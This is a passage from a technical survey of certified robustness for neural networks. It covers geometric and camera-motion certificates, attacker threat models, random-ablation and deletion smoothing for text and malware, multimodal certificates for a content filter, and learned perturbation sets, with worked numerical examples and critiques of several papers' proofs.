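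This works on small pictures. For MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to ten degrees, the classifier was right on 82%, and for 81% Fischer and colleagues could prove that the answer matched the original's. For shifts of up to one pixel the shares were 75% and 59%. A cheaper version estimates E from the training pictures, so that it covers about 99% of pictures instead of all. It certified correct answers for 91 of 100 digits under rotations of up to 30 degrees. (These are corrected results. The published paper had different figures because of a bug, which members of the TSS team pointed out.)

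### Transformations that combine exactly

TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) first separates transformations that have an interpolation error from those that don't. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call a transformation **resolvable** if applying it twice equals applying it once with some combined parameter. Brightness is the simplest case, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours using bell-curve weights, is also resolvable, because two blurs equal a single blur whose squared width is the sum of their squared widths. Shifts by whole pixels are resolvable too, given a suitable way of filling the edges.

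The combined parameter need not be a plain sum. TSS describes a joint change of brightness and contrast as eᵏ(x + b). Applying it with k₁ and b₁ and then with k₂ and b₂ gives the same kind of change, with

k = k₁ + k₂ and b = b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂.

The size of the second brightness shift's effect depends on the first contrast change. The certificate has to account for this, but the formula still covers every picture.

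For resolvable transformations, noise on the parameter is enough, and its shape can follow the transformation. Blur can be added but never subtracted, so Li, Rimanic and colleagues draw its squared width from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. If the mean is m and the winning class has a vote share of pA, the certificate covers every blur with a squared width below

m × ln(1/(2(1 − pA))).

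With m = 10 and pA = 0.99, the limit is about 39. Exponential noise gave a larger average radius than uniform or folded Gaussian noise on all three datasets tested.

Rotation and scaling use interpolation and are not resolvable. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call them **differentially resolvable**, because a resolvable change can still bridge the difference between any two rotated versions of a picture. The simplest such bridge is to add the difference, pixel by pixel. This leads to a different proof:

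1. **Sample.** Rotate x by N angles spaced evenly over the range.
2. **Certify each sample.** Apply ordinary smoothing with Gaussian pixel noise to each rotated picture. All must receive the same answer. Let R be the smallest certified ℓ2 radius among them.
3. **Measure the gaps.** Find a number M such that every rotation of x within the range lies within an ℓ2 distance M of some sampled one.
4. **Compare.** If M is less than R, the balls around the samples cover every angle in the range.

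For the white stroke, turning by half a degree moves the picture by about 0.32, so samples one degree apart would be enough if each had a certified radius of 0.5. Photographs contain more detail and need finer steps. To find M, TSS compares pictures at many angles between each pair of samples and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the angles in between. These comparisons are fast because they don't run the network. With 556 samples and 200 angles between each pair, they took less than two seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture.

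The proof replaces one huge ball with a chain of small ones. It also partly supports the "bedrock" claim by Mangal and colleagues, because the rotation proofs of TSS and of Fischer and colleagues both rely on certificates for small pixel changes, although DeepG's does not. Fischer and colleagues expect any progress on ℓp certificates to improve their method directly.

The ImageNet results below come from 500 test images, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. The last two columns give accuracy under the strongest attacks that Li, Rimanic and colleagues tried.

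| Transformation | Limit | Certified accuracy | TSS under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur | squared width 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift | 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the smoothed classifier is far more robust than the ordinary one, and the certificate proves nearly all of that robustness. The 30.4% certified accuracy for rotations was, according to Li, Rimanic and colleagues, the first rigorous result of its kind on ImageNet. But the benefit of certifying rotations on large photographs is the proof itself, since under actual attacks the smoothed classifier did hardly better than the undefended network on rotations, and it did worse on scaling. This is because it has to classify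 photographs with added pixel noise, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs to 46.2%, compared with 72.2% for the classifier that faces noise only on brightness and contrast.

### Faster proofs and moving cameras

The main advance since then is speed. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA developed Super-DeepG, which keeps DeepG's reasoning but replaces its slow parts. They proved that the best-fitting line in DeepG's first step always touches at least one sample. Their program can therefore try each sample, compute the best slope by formula and keep the best result, without calling an optimisation program. It also checks the gaps all at once on a fixed grid, instead of splitting intervals one after another, so a graphics processor can handle all pixels in parallel.

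Super-DeepG and DeepG both certified 98% of MNIST pictures for rotations up to 30 degrees, but Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per picture and DeepG took 211. On CIFAR-10, both certified 65% for rotations up to ten degrees, with Super-DeepG taking 7.6 seconds per picture and DeepG about 40 minutes. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Super-DeepG also certified 18% of pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for rotations up to five degrees, using a network with no special training for rotations. These certificates are deterministic, but the pictures are much smaller than those TSS handles.

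The extra speed mattered more than a finer bound. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) introduced bounds made of several line segments per pixel. With six-degree pieces on MNIST, these bounds certified 91% of the pictures, against 86% for Super-DeepG's single lines. With one-degree pieces, Super-DeepG reached 98% and was still much faster.

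Durand and colleagues widened the list of transformations. Rotating a picture in its own plane corresponds to a camera that rolls, but a real camera also turns sideways, tips up and down, and moves. They derived formulas for all these movements, assuming that the scene is flat, as a road sign or a runway nearly is, and that nothing blocks the view. The change from one view of a flat scene to another is known as a homography. If a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance t from the picture's centre takes its value from the distance

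f × tan(ψ + arctan(t/f)),

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100 and a turn of five degrees, the centre of the picture moves by 8.7 pixels, but a point 50 pixels to one side moves by 11.4. No shift or in-plane rotation has this effect.

Durand and colleagues tested models from the neural-network verification competitions on movements in one direction only, and the models did badly. For sideways turns between zero and five degrees, the researchers certified 25% of MNIST pictures and 7% of CIFAR-10 pictures. They certified no traffic sign for any of the six movements, although many of those runs timed out. They also tested a classifier, trained without any robustness objective, that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified its answer on 16% of pictures against camera movements of ten centimetres, and on 1% against camera rotations of one degree.

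These numbers do not measure how often the networks fail, because the bounds on each pixel still allow some pictures that no camera movement produces. The bounds also loosen as the range of movement grows. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% at one degree to zero at ten. Splitting the range into smaller pieces, which helped so much for ordinary rotations, might recover part of that loss. Loose bounds are a less likely explanation for the runway results, because the movements there are so small.

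### Changes nobody listed

These certificates cover only the transformations someone has listed. As with norm balls, this is a weakness because an attacker can use a change outside the set, such as a shadow or a reflection.

A certificate for rotation covers only the images that a particular formula produces, not everything that people would call a rotation. All the rotations of one photograph form a curve in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and rotating the photograph and then altering a few pixels produces an image that is not on this curve. To represent an attacker who doesn't perform the transformation exactly, Li, Rimanic and colleagues allowed an additional pixel change of ℓ2 length 0.05. On ImageNet, for rotation combined with a change of brightness, this lowered certified accuracy only from 26.8% to 26.6%.

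Other details of the formula matter too. TSS's brightness change allows pixel values above 1 or below 0, which an image file would cut off. Rotating a picture leaves empty corners that the software has to fill. For camera turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of pictures when the empty areas were filled with black and 42% when they were filled with a mirror image of the content, though a real camera would capture neither there.

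The reply to the objection is that a listed change at least has a known meaning. A car rotated by ten degrees is still a car, as Li, Rimanic and colleagues put it, and the limit has a physical unit. An engineer can compare ten degrees, or ten centimetres, with how far a camera mount can slip, but can't do the same with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Durand and colleagues have this use in mind, because systems in regulated fields such as aviation need evidence covering the conditions they can be expected to meet, including camera movement.

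Li, Rimanic and colleagues also tested whether their training helps with changes it did not cover. They took a classifier trained for blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, and ran it on CIFAR-10 pictures with severe artificial fog, snow, frost and other corruptions. It got 67.4% right, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for AugMix, then the leading method for such corruptions. On ImageNet it scored 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix. These results are encouraging, but they are measured accuracies without a proof, and the corruptions were not chosen to make the classifier fail.

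The reply is therefore strongest when there is no attacker. The effects of wear, weather and vibration don't depend on what a certificate covers, so a list that includes the common ones is worth having even if it is incomplete.

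## The case for starting from what an attacker can do

If a certificate is meant to provide security, S(x) should contain the changes a real attacker would make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most research on defenses had not considered what those changes would be. Well over fifty papers assumed the same attacker, who receives a random test image and may alter it only within a small norm ball. Few discussed a real system that such an attacker would threaten.

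Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The perturbation family then follows from which parts of the input the attacker can reach, how much effort or money each change takes, and what the input must still do afterwards. For example, a spam message must still deliver its advertisement, and a malicious program must still run.

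### What limits real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by what they are able to submit.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
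| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Disguising a banned visitor's face while guards are watching |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The first class most closely matches a small norm ball, and they found no convincing example of it. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with odd cropping or a wide border. A subtle change can help an attacker stay undetected for longer, but if it fails, the attacker can usually try a more obvious one.

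Many papers cited the danger that someone might alter a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to handle a missing sign anyway.

An attacker may not need to perturb an input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Training for norm-ball robustness often makes this attack easier because it raises the error rate on ordinary inputs.

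They also tested the best ℓ∞ defense for MNIST at the time, the adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues. They left each digit's stroke and its immediate surroundings alone and altered the rest of the background without limit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts.

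Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. His co-authors treat any rise in ordinary error as a loss of security, but Goodfellow replied that it matters more whether attackers can easily find an error, repeat it and reuse it against other models. The right balance depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow also defended work on small-norm perturbations as basic research that might help security later.

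A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, so the threat model doesn't need to specify the attacker's knowledge. But a certificate does need a starting point x, and an attacker who composes a spam image from scratch doesn't have one. Certificates therefore suit the first two classes in the table, along with attackers in the other classes who in practice modify an existing input.

### Certificates from random subsets

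Some attackers can change a few parts of an input arbitrarily but cannot change the rest. They might put a sticker on a road sign or control a few words of a document. The natural measure for such changes is the ℓ0 size, the number of altered parts. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) certifies robustness to these changes with a form of smoothing that hides most of the input instead of adding noise. The base classifier receives a few randomly chosen parts, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common answer over many such samples.

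Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the words or word fragments a language model reads. The classifier receives 10 of them at random, and an attacker alters 3.

1. **Count the clean samples.** A sample is clean if all 3 altered tokens are among the 90 hidden ones. The chance of this is (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.727.
2. **Compare the votes.** From a clean sample, the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the original text, so it gives the same answer.
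3. **Bound the loss.** Only the other 27.3% of samples can change their votes, so the winner loses at most 27.3 percentage points.
4. **Set the threshold.** In a two-class vote, the winner is safe if its share was above 0.5 + 0.273 = 0.773.

The argument works for any base classifier and any replacement tokens. In practice, one estimates the winning class's share by sampling and puts a confidence bound on it, as in ordinary smoothing.

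The number of tokens kept determines how much the certificate can cover. For a text of 100 tokens and two classes, the same calculation gives:

| Tokens kept | Vote needed for 1 edit | Vote needed for 3 edits | Most edits a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 55% | over 64.4% | 12 |
| 10 | over 60% | over 77.3% | 6 |
| 20 | over 70% | over 99.2% | 3 |
| 50 | impossible | impossible | 0 |

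Keeping fewer tokens lets the certificate cover more edits but makes the text harder to classify. Levine and Feizi found the same trade-off with pixels on MNIST. Their smoothed classifier was right on about 32% of digits when it kept 5 of the 784 pixels, and on about 97% when it kept 45. With 45 pixels, the median certificate covered any change to 8 pixels. The strongest attacks they tried needed to change a median of 31 pixels, so the certificate is conservative.

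Painting a hidden pixel black would make it look like part of the background, so Levine and Feizi encode a brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no brightness produces.

### Patches

A patch is an altered region of limited area, such as a sticker. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi reached a median certificate of 16 changed pixels. This certificate holds whichever 16 pixels change, so it also covers every patch of up to 16 pixels. A square patch of that size is four pixels by four, or about 0.03% of a 224-by-224 photograph, and a sticker on a stop sign would usually take up far more.

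The pixels of a patch are next to each other, though, and a certificate can use this. Suppose the classifier receives only one vertical band of an MNIST digit at a time, four pixels wide, and bands that run off the right edge continue on the left. There are 28 such bands, and a patch of five by five pixels touches at most 8 of them. If the classifier predicts the same digit from 23 bands, it still predicts that digit from at least 15 after the attack, so the majority vote doesn't change. Computing all 28 predictions takes only 28 runs of the classifier, so the certificate doesn't depend on sampling.

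With 45 scattered pixels, the same patch would leave only 22% of the samples clean, too few for any certificate. The improvement comes entirely from the attacker having only one sticker and being unable to scatter 25 altered pixels over the picture. But a digit is hard to classify from such a narrow band, so the base classifier may not give the correct class enough votes.

### Word substitutions and prompt tokens

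Researchers define the allowed word substitutions in two ways. The first definition allows only listed synonyms as replacements. Even so, 20 words with four synonyms each give about 95 trillion sentences. Bound propagation can cover them all by drawing a box around the numerical encodings of each word and its synonyms. The second definition allows any replacement for up to d words, which gives the ℓ0 set from the example above.

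In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) address the second set for large language models, and they test their system with ChatGPT-3.5. The system first shortens the text to its most informative words. It then makes many copies with randomly chosen words replaced by synonyms, discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the main group, and takes a vote. They report an average certified radius of 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for plain masking, an earlier method.

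These radii do not certify the original text. They count changes to the shortened version, but an attacker edits the full text, and one edit there could alter which words survive the shortening. A second problem is that the random-subset proof relies on hidden words having no influence on a sample. CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the removed word, so an altered word can still affect the vote. Wang and colleagues also multiply the largest possible change in the vote by a "stability" factor between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 enlarges the radius, which is then only as reliable as the estimate of that factor.

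For chatbot prompts, the text an attacker can edit determines the set of perturbations. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, note that an application adds its own instructions and formatting around the user's message. An attacker can edit only the message, so the paper's defense always keeps the rest, hides a random share of the message's tokens, and takes a vote on whether to refuse the request.

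The idea is sound, but the published certificate is not. The proof shows that the winner's lead must exceed twice the share of samples containing an altered token. In the 100-token example, the lead must exceed 2 × 0.273, or about 55 percentage points. The paper's theorem and algorithm instead require a lead of more than 1 − 2 × 0.727, which is negative, so a winner with 51% of the vote would pass. The paper recommends keeping 70% of the tokens and reports a median radius of eight for that setting, but its proof implies that keeping half or more of the tokens cannot certify a single edit.

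Cheng and colleagues also list insertions and deletions among the attacker's options, but their proof compares the two messages position by position. If an attacker inserts one word at the start, every later word shifts by one place, so nearly every position changes.

### Insertions and deletions

Edit distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, so inserting a word at the start counts as one edit. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness within a given edit distance by smoothing with random deletions. It deletes each element of the sequence with a fixed probability p, runs the base classifier on what remains, and takes a vote over many such runs.

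Random deletions alone can protect against insertions and substitutions. Suppose an attacker turns A B C D into A X C D E by substituting X for B and inserting E. Deleting B from the original and X and E from the altered version leaves A C D, the longest subsequence the two share. Whenever the random deletions remove everything the attacker changed, the classifier receives the same kind of sample from both sequences. Huang and colleagues build their proof around the shared subsequence.

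If an attacker substitutes r elements, the chance that the deletions remove them all is pʳ. With p = 0.9 and r = 3 this is 0.729, almost the same as in the example with 10 tokens out of 100. The other samples may all turn against the winner, so a winner with vote share μ keeps its majority as long as

μ − (1 − pʳ) > ½.

With p = 0.9 and a vote share of 90%, this certifies four edits. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of substitutions, insertions and deletions.

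They tested the method on MalConv, a malware detector that reads a program as a sequence of bytes. Certified accuracy was 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, with about a thousand runs of the detector per program. Checking every program within that distance would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. The formula implies that, even with a unanimous vote, a majority rule can certify 128 edits only if p, the probability of deleting each byte, is at least 0.9946. On average, that leaves at most about 5,400 bytes of a one-megabyte program.

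A certificate can also take the attacker's goals into account. Malware authors want the detector to pass a malicious program, and they rarely gain anything when it flags a harmless one. Huang and colleagues therefore let the detector flag a program with less than half of the vote. If 20% is enough, a malicious program that gets 90% of the vote to flag it is certified against 11 edits instead of four. The lower threshold also raises more false alarms, and certificates for harmless programs cover fewer edits.

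A robustness certificate can also measure edits in machine instructions instead of bytes. Rewriting a whole instruction then counts as one edit, however many bytes it contains. This fits how attackers work, since they must keep the program running.

Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Many known attacks make small local edits one after another, so more edits take more work. Gilmer and colleagues had already doubted that malware authors would limit themselves to small edits, since they can encrypt or rewrite most of a program without changing what it does. A limit of 128 bytes is about 0.01% of a one-megabyte program. The certificate is useful against attackers who must work for each edit, but not against those who can rebuild the whole file with an automatic tool.

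### Attackers who change an image and its text

Many systems now read text and images together, and an attacker may be able to change both. A certificate for either input assumes that the other stays the same, so having both certificates doesn't protect against an attacker who makes a permitted change to each at once.

This can be worked out with the two kinds of smoothing described so far. Suppose a system reads a photograph with a text of 100 tokens. For each vote, it keeps 10 random tokens and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the photograph. The winning answer has 90% of the vote. Altering 3 tokens can lower this to 62.7% at worst, and changing the photograph by an ℓ2 length of 0.5 can lower it to 61.1%. Both are still majorities. For an attacker who does both, the worst case is as follows:

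1. **Text.** 27.3% of the samples contain an altered token. At worst, all of them had voted for the winner and now vote against it.
2. **What remains.** The winner still has 62.7 percentage points, all from the 72.7% of samples that are clean. Within that group its share is 86.2%.
3. **Image.** The Gaussian formula applies to this group. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.862) − 0.5/0.5) ≈ 53.6%.
4. **Total.** 53.6% of 72.7% is about 39%, so the winner can lose.

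*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) solves the general problem. Its text noise usually replaces tokens with random ones, so samples no longer divide neatly into clean and altered. Instead, each noisy pair of text and image has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the altered input divided by its probability under the original. This ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the image's.

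The worst possible classifier votes for the winner on the pairs with the lowest ratios, because those become rarest after the attack. To find it, Delattre and colleagues raise a cutoff on the ratio until the pairs below it account for the winner's measured vote share. They then compute how probable the same pairs are under the altered input, which gives the lowest share the winner can have. With text alone, many samples have the same ratio, so a cutoff may not give exactly the required share. The Gaussian noise on the image breaks these ties, so there is always exactly one right cutoff. Finally, they repeat the calculation for every permitted change to the text, or use the symmetry of the noise to find the worst one directly.

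They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a filter that labels combinations of text and image as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 examples from a collection of hateful memes, choosing ones whose text and image were each safe alone but unsafe together. The attacker may add tokens at the end of the text and change the image by a limited ℓ2 distance. The table gives averages for the 100 or so examples on which at least one method certified some robustness.

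| Certificate | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

The joint guarantee is only slightly smaller than the separate ones, but computing it takes about 500 seconds per example on a fast graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

These radii are large partly because of the decision rule. The smoothed filter labels a pair as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) receive that label. At σ = 1, an image with half of its copies labeled unsafe then has a radius of 3.9, while a majority vote would give it zero. The low threshold makes sense for a filter that must not miss unsafe material, but a few noisy copies mislabeled as unsafe are enough to block a harmless post.

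The results also depend heavily on where the attacker can edit. If the attacker can change any token instead of only adding some at the end, the average joint certificate shrinks from 3.07 tokens to 0.33. To certify this larger set of edits, noise has to be added to the whole text. At the noise level used in most of the experiments, the smoothed filter was right on about a third of the examples with noise on the whole text, compared with 91% with noise only on the added part.

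Hiding random parts of both inputs, as in the random-subset method, did not work here. When Delattre and colleagues kept half of the text and half of the image, none of 100 examples passed the certification threshold. Random subsets work when the evidence is spread over the whole input, as it may be in a malicious program. But a hateful meme often depends on a few words and one detail of the picture, and a random subset is likely to miss one of them.

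### Edits and meaning

All the text certificates above limit the number of edits, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "The plot made sense" and "The plot made no sense" differ by one insertion. A classifier of film reviews should label them differently, but a certificate for a single edit would guarantee that they get the same label.

For the mathematics problems that Wang and colleagues used, a valid certificate for replacing any one word would mean that the model's answer stays the same when "three apples" becomes "seven apples". Delattre and colleagues found the same problem in their own data, where one meme has the caption "Look how many people love you", which is harmless by itself but not beside its picture. Replacing "love" with "hate" can flip the filter's judgement, as it arguably should, and they conclude that no certificate for single-token edits is possible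 in that case.

Allowing only synonyms removes the worst cases, but near-synonyms can differ in tone, and deciding which ones preserve the meaning requires human judges or another model. The problem is smaller for malware, because little harm is done if an edit breaks a malicious program and the detector still flags it. A certificate may therefore safely cover edits that no attacker would make.

Edit limits also leave out changes that preserve the meaning. "The film was a waste of two hours" and "I regret every minute I spent watching it" express much the same opinion but share no words. Turning one into the other takes eight substitutions, more than twice the average radius that Wang and colleagues report for much longer news articles. In the classification by Gilmer and colleagues, this is a content-preserving change, and anyone with a language model can easily produce it. A limit of a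 few words therefore suits an attacker who can change only a few words, but not one who writes the whole message.

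## The case for learning the family from data

Nobody has a formula for every way that snow, dusk or a scratched lens alters a photograph, but people can collect photographs of the same scene in different conditions. The argument for learning a perturbation family from data is that such examples can replace the formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, point out that methods for certified robustness need a mathematically defined set, while many changes that people easily ignore are virtually impossible to write as equations. Their method needs only pairs of inputs, an original x and an altered version x̃, and makes no assumption about the kind of alteration.

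### Learning a set from pairs

Wong and Kolter train a generator g, a neural network that takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered picture g(z, x). The list z, called a latent code, describes the change. If fog were the only change, a single number could be enough. Suppose fog of thickness z mixes each pixel with light grey (0.8), so that a pixel of brightness p becomes (1 − 0.1z)p + 0.08z. At z = 2, two pixels of brightness 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.64 and 0.40. A generator would have to learn a rule like this from the pairs alone.

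The perturbation set contains everything that the generator can produce from codes up to a certain length:

**S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}**

This is a norm ball in the space of codes, and the generator turns it into a curved set of pictures. In the fog example, ε = 2 allows every thickness from 0 to 2. It also allows negative codes, which produce pictures with more contrast than the original, although the examples included none.

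The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks:

1. **Encoder.** It receives both x and x̃, and outputs a bell-curve distribution over codes for the change between them.
2. **Prior network.** It receives only x, and outputs a distribution over the codes that are plausible for that picture.
3. **Decoder.** This is the generator g, which rebuilds x̃ from x and a code.

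Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. The penalty keeps the codes of real changes close to the centre of the prior distribution, so a ball around that centre can contain them. The length of z in the formula is its distance from this centre, scaled by the spread of the prior. Wong and Kolter set ε to the radius of the smallest such ball that contains the average code of every pair in a separate validation set.

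"Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning" defines two properties that a learned set should have. A set has the **necessary subset** property if it contains a picture within a distance δ, the approximation error, of the real altered picture x̃. It has the **sufficient likelihood** property if x̃ has at least a certain probability when the latent code is drawn at random. The first property matters for certificates, because a set without it misses real changes. The second matters more for training on random samples from the set.

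Wong and Kolter prove that training the autoencoder well enough guarantees both properties for the pairs it fits, though they note that real networks may not reach the theoretical limits. They also measured the errors on test pairs. Each number in the table is a squared difference averaged over the pixels. The last column gives the largest difference from x̃ that an attack found within the set.

| Changes | Closest picture in the set | Random picture in the set | Furthest picture found |
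|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, rotated, resized and shifted | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, weather and digital corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Photographs of rooms and objects in different lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

The rows are not directly comparable. In another test on MNIST, Wong and Kolter learned the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 from examples and reported an error of at least 0.25 for the closest picture in the learned set. Leaving the picture unchanged would give a squared error of at most 0.09 if brightness ran from 0 to 1, so the MNIST errors are probably on a stretched scale. The closest picture was also hardly better than a random one from the learned set, which had an error of 0.32. The method works poorly here because unstructured noise is hard to summarise in a code. An exact formula is preferable wherever one exists.

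One altered copy per digit was enough for the method to reach an approximation error of 0.10, as good as with an unlimited supply of copies. But pairs can be hard to collect, because a photographer has to capture the same scene twice with only the perturbation changed. The CIFAR-10 corruptions come from image-processing software, so even their "fog" has a formula. The lighting data are a better test of the original argument, because they consist of about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights.

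### What the two properties leave out

Both properties concern whether real changes are inside the set, but don't require pictures with a different true label to be outside it. For example, the set of all possible pictures has the necessary subset property with zero error, but no useful classifier could have a certificate for it.

Sufficient likelihood restricts the set somewhat, but only on average. Wong and Kolter show why this is not enough with a function that is zero almost everywhere and has one narrow spike. If the spike is 100 units high and 0.0002 wide, the function's average under a standard bell curve is below 0.01. Similarly, a generator could produce good pictures from nearly every code and unrecognisable ones from a few, and a certificate has to cover those few as well.

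They do not consider a large maximum error bad in itself, since two rotations of the same digit can differ in most of their white pixels. For the same reason, pixel distance cannot be used to tell whether the label has changed. They also prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, to avoid underestimating an attacker. But a certificate over a set that is too large can require the model to give a wrong answer. At the full radius for lighting, the attacks on their model began to produce dark shadows that obscured the objects it had to label.

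### Keeping examples of other classes out

Projected Displacement instead uses data to find out which changes lead towards another class. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. They measure a change by how far it goes in the worst unsafe direction, relative to the distance at which the label changes.

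The true boundary between classes is unknown, so they use training pictures from other classes. Take the toy picture x = (0.6, 0.3), an "eight", and suppose the training data contain a "two" at (0.3, 0.7). The calculation for a change δ has three steps:

1. **Direction.** The difference between the two pictures is (−0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Dividing by the length gives the unsafe direction u = (−0.6, 0.8).
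2. **Limit.** The label must change somewhere before the "two", so Muthukumar and colleagues take half the distance, 0.25, as a rough limit.
3. **Threat.** Compute how far δ goes in the direction u, counting backward movement as zero, and divide by the limit. With several examples, take the largest result.

The change (−0.12, 0.16) points directly toward the "two". Its length is 0.2, so its threat is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The change (0.16, 0.12) is at right angles to u, so its threat is zero. Both changes have the same ℓ2 length, so an ℓ2 ball centered at zero contains either both or neither.

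Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, if threat is computed with perfect knowledge of the true labels, no change with a threat below 1 can alter the true label. However, anyone with that knowledge would already have a perfect classifier. The practical version uses 50 pictures from each of the other classes, which gives 49,950 unsafe directions on ImageNet. A photograph of the usual size has 150,528 colour values, so there are at least 100,578 dimensions in which a change of any size has zero threat, and nothing guarantees that all these changes are harmless.

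Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet photographs to compare Projected Displacement with other measures. They treated the corruptions as safe changes, and replacing a photograph with one from a different class as an unsafe change. Many corruptions were as large as the unsafe changes when measured by ℓ∞, so any ℓ∞ limit that excluded the unsafe changes also excluded several safe ones. A limit on Projected Displacement could exclude the unsafe changes and still admit most corruptions.

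DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity, separated the two groups about equally well. But it needs those judgements, attackers can fool networks of this kind, and the set of pictures within a given DreamSim distance has an irregular shape. The set for Projected Displacement has flat sides, which makes it easy to move a picture back inside during an attack. Projected Displacement can also account for which part of the picture matters. In one example, corrupting only the background produced a threat of 1.4, which fell to zero when the calculation included only the object.

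This comparison favors Projected Displacement over norms, but the test was fairly easy. Swapping a whole photograph is a much cruder change than an attacker would make to alter a label. Projected Displacement and DreamSim also both gave high threat scores to the most severe weather corruptions, which were labeled safe in the test. Muthukumar and colleagues argue that these corruptions remove most of the information in the picture, which suggests that some of the changes labeled safe were not.

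The paper offers no certificate for Projected Displacement. It tests models by attacking them with changes that have both a small threat and an ℓ∞ size of at most 16/255. The best model resisted attack on 32% of pictures, compared with 25% for the whole ℓ∞ ball. The 32% may be too high, because the researchers ran ordinary ℓ∞ attacks and then moved the results into the smaller set instead of designing an attack for it. An ℓ∞ certificate at 16/255 would cover this restricted set, but not the blurs and heavy noise that make the measure attractive.

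### Certificates by smoothing over the code

Wong and Kolter certify robustness over a set learned with a generator by applying ordinary randomized smoothing to the code instead of the pixels. They use 10,000 noisy codes per picture and obtain a certified radius in the space of codes.

A length in this space has no physical unit, so each radius is described by the share of real corruptions it contains. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 2.7 contains the codes of a quarter of the corrupted pictures, a radius of 3.9 contains half, and a radius of 10.2 contains three quarters. The table gives certified accuracy at those radii.

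| Noise σ | Accuracy on original pictures | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

(The 86.7% at radius 2.7 is probably a copying error. It equals the accuracy on original pictures, which would mean that every correct answer had a certificate of at least 2.7, yet fewer than half still have one at 3.9.)

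The codes also group corruptions by type. Defocus blur and JPEG compression mostly lie within a radius of 3.9, while leaving out codes longer than 5 removes snow, frost and fog. The certificates in the table therefore don't cover most of the weather effects that motivated the method.

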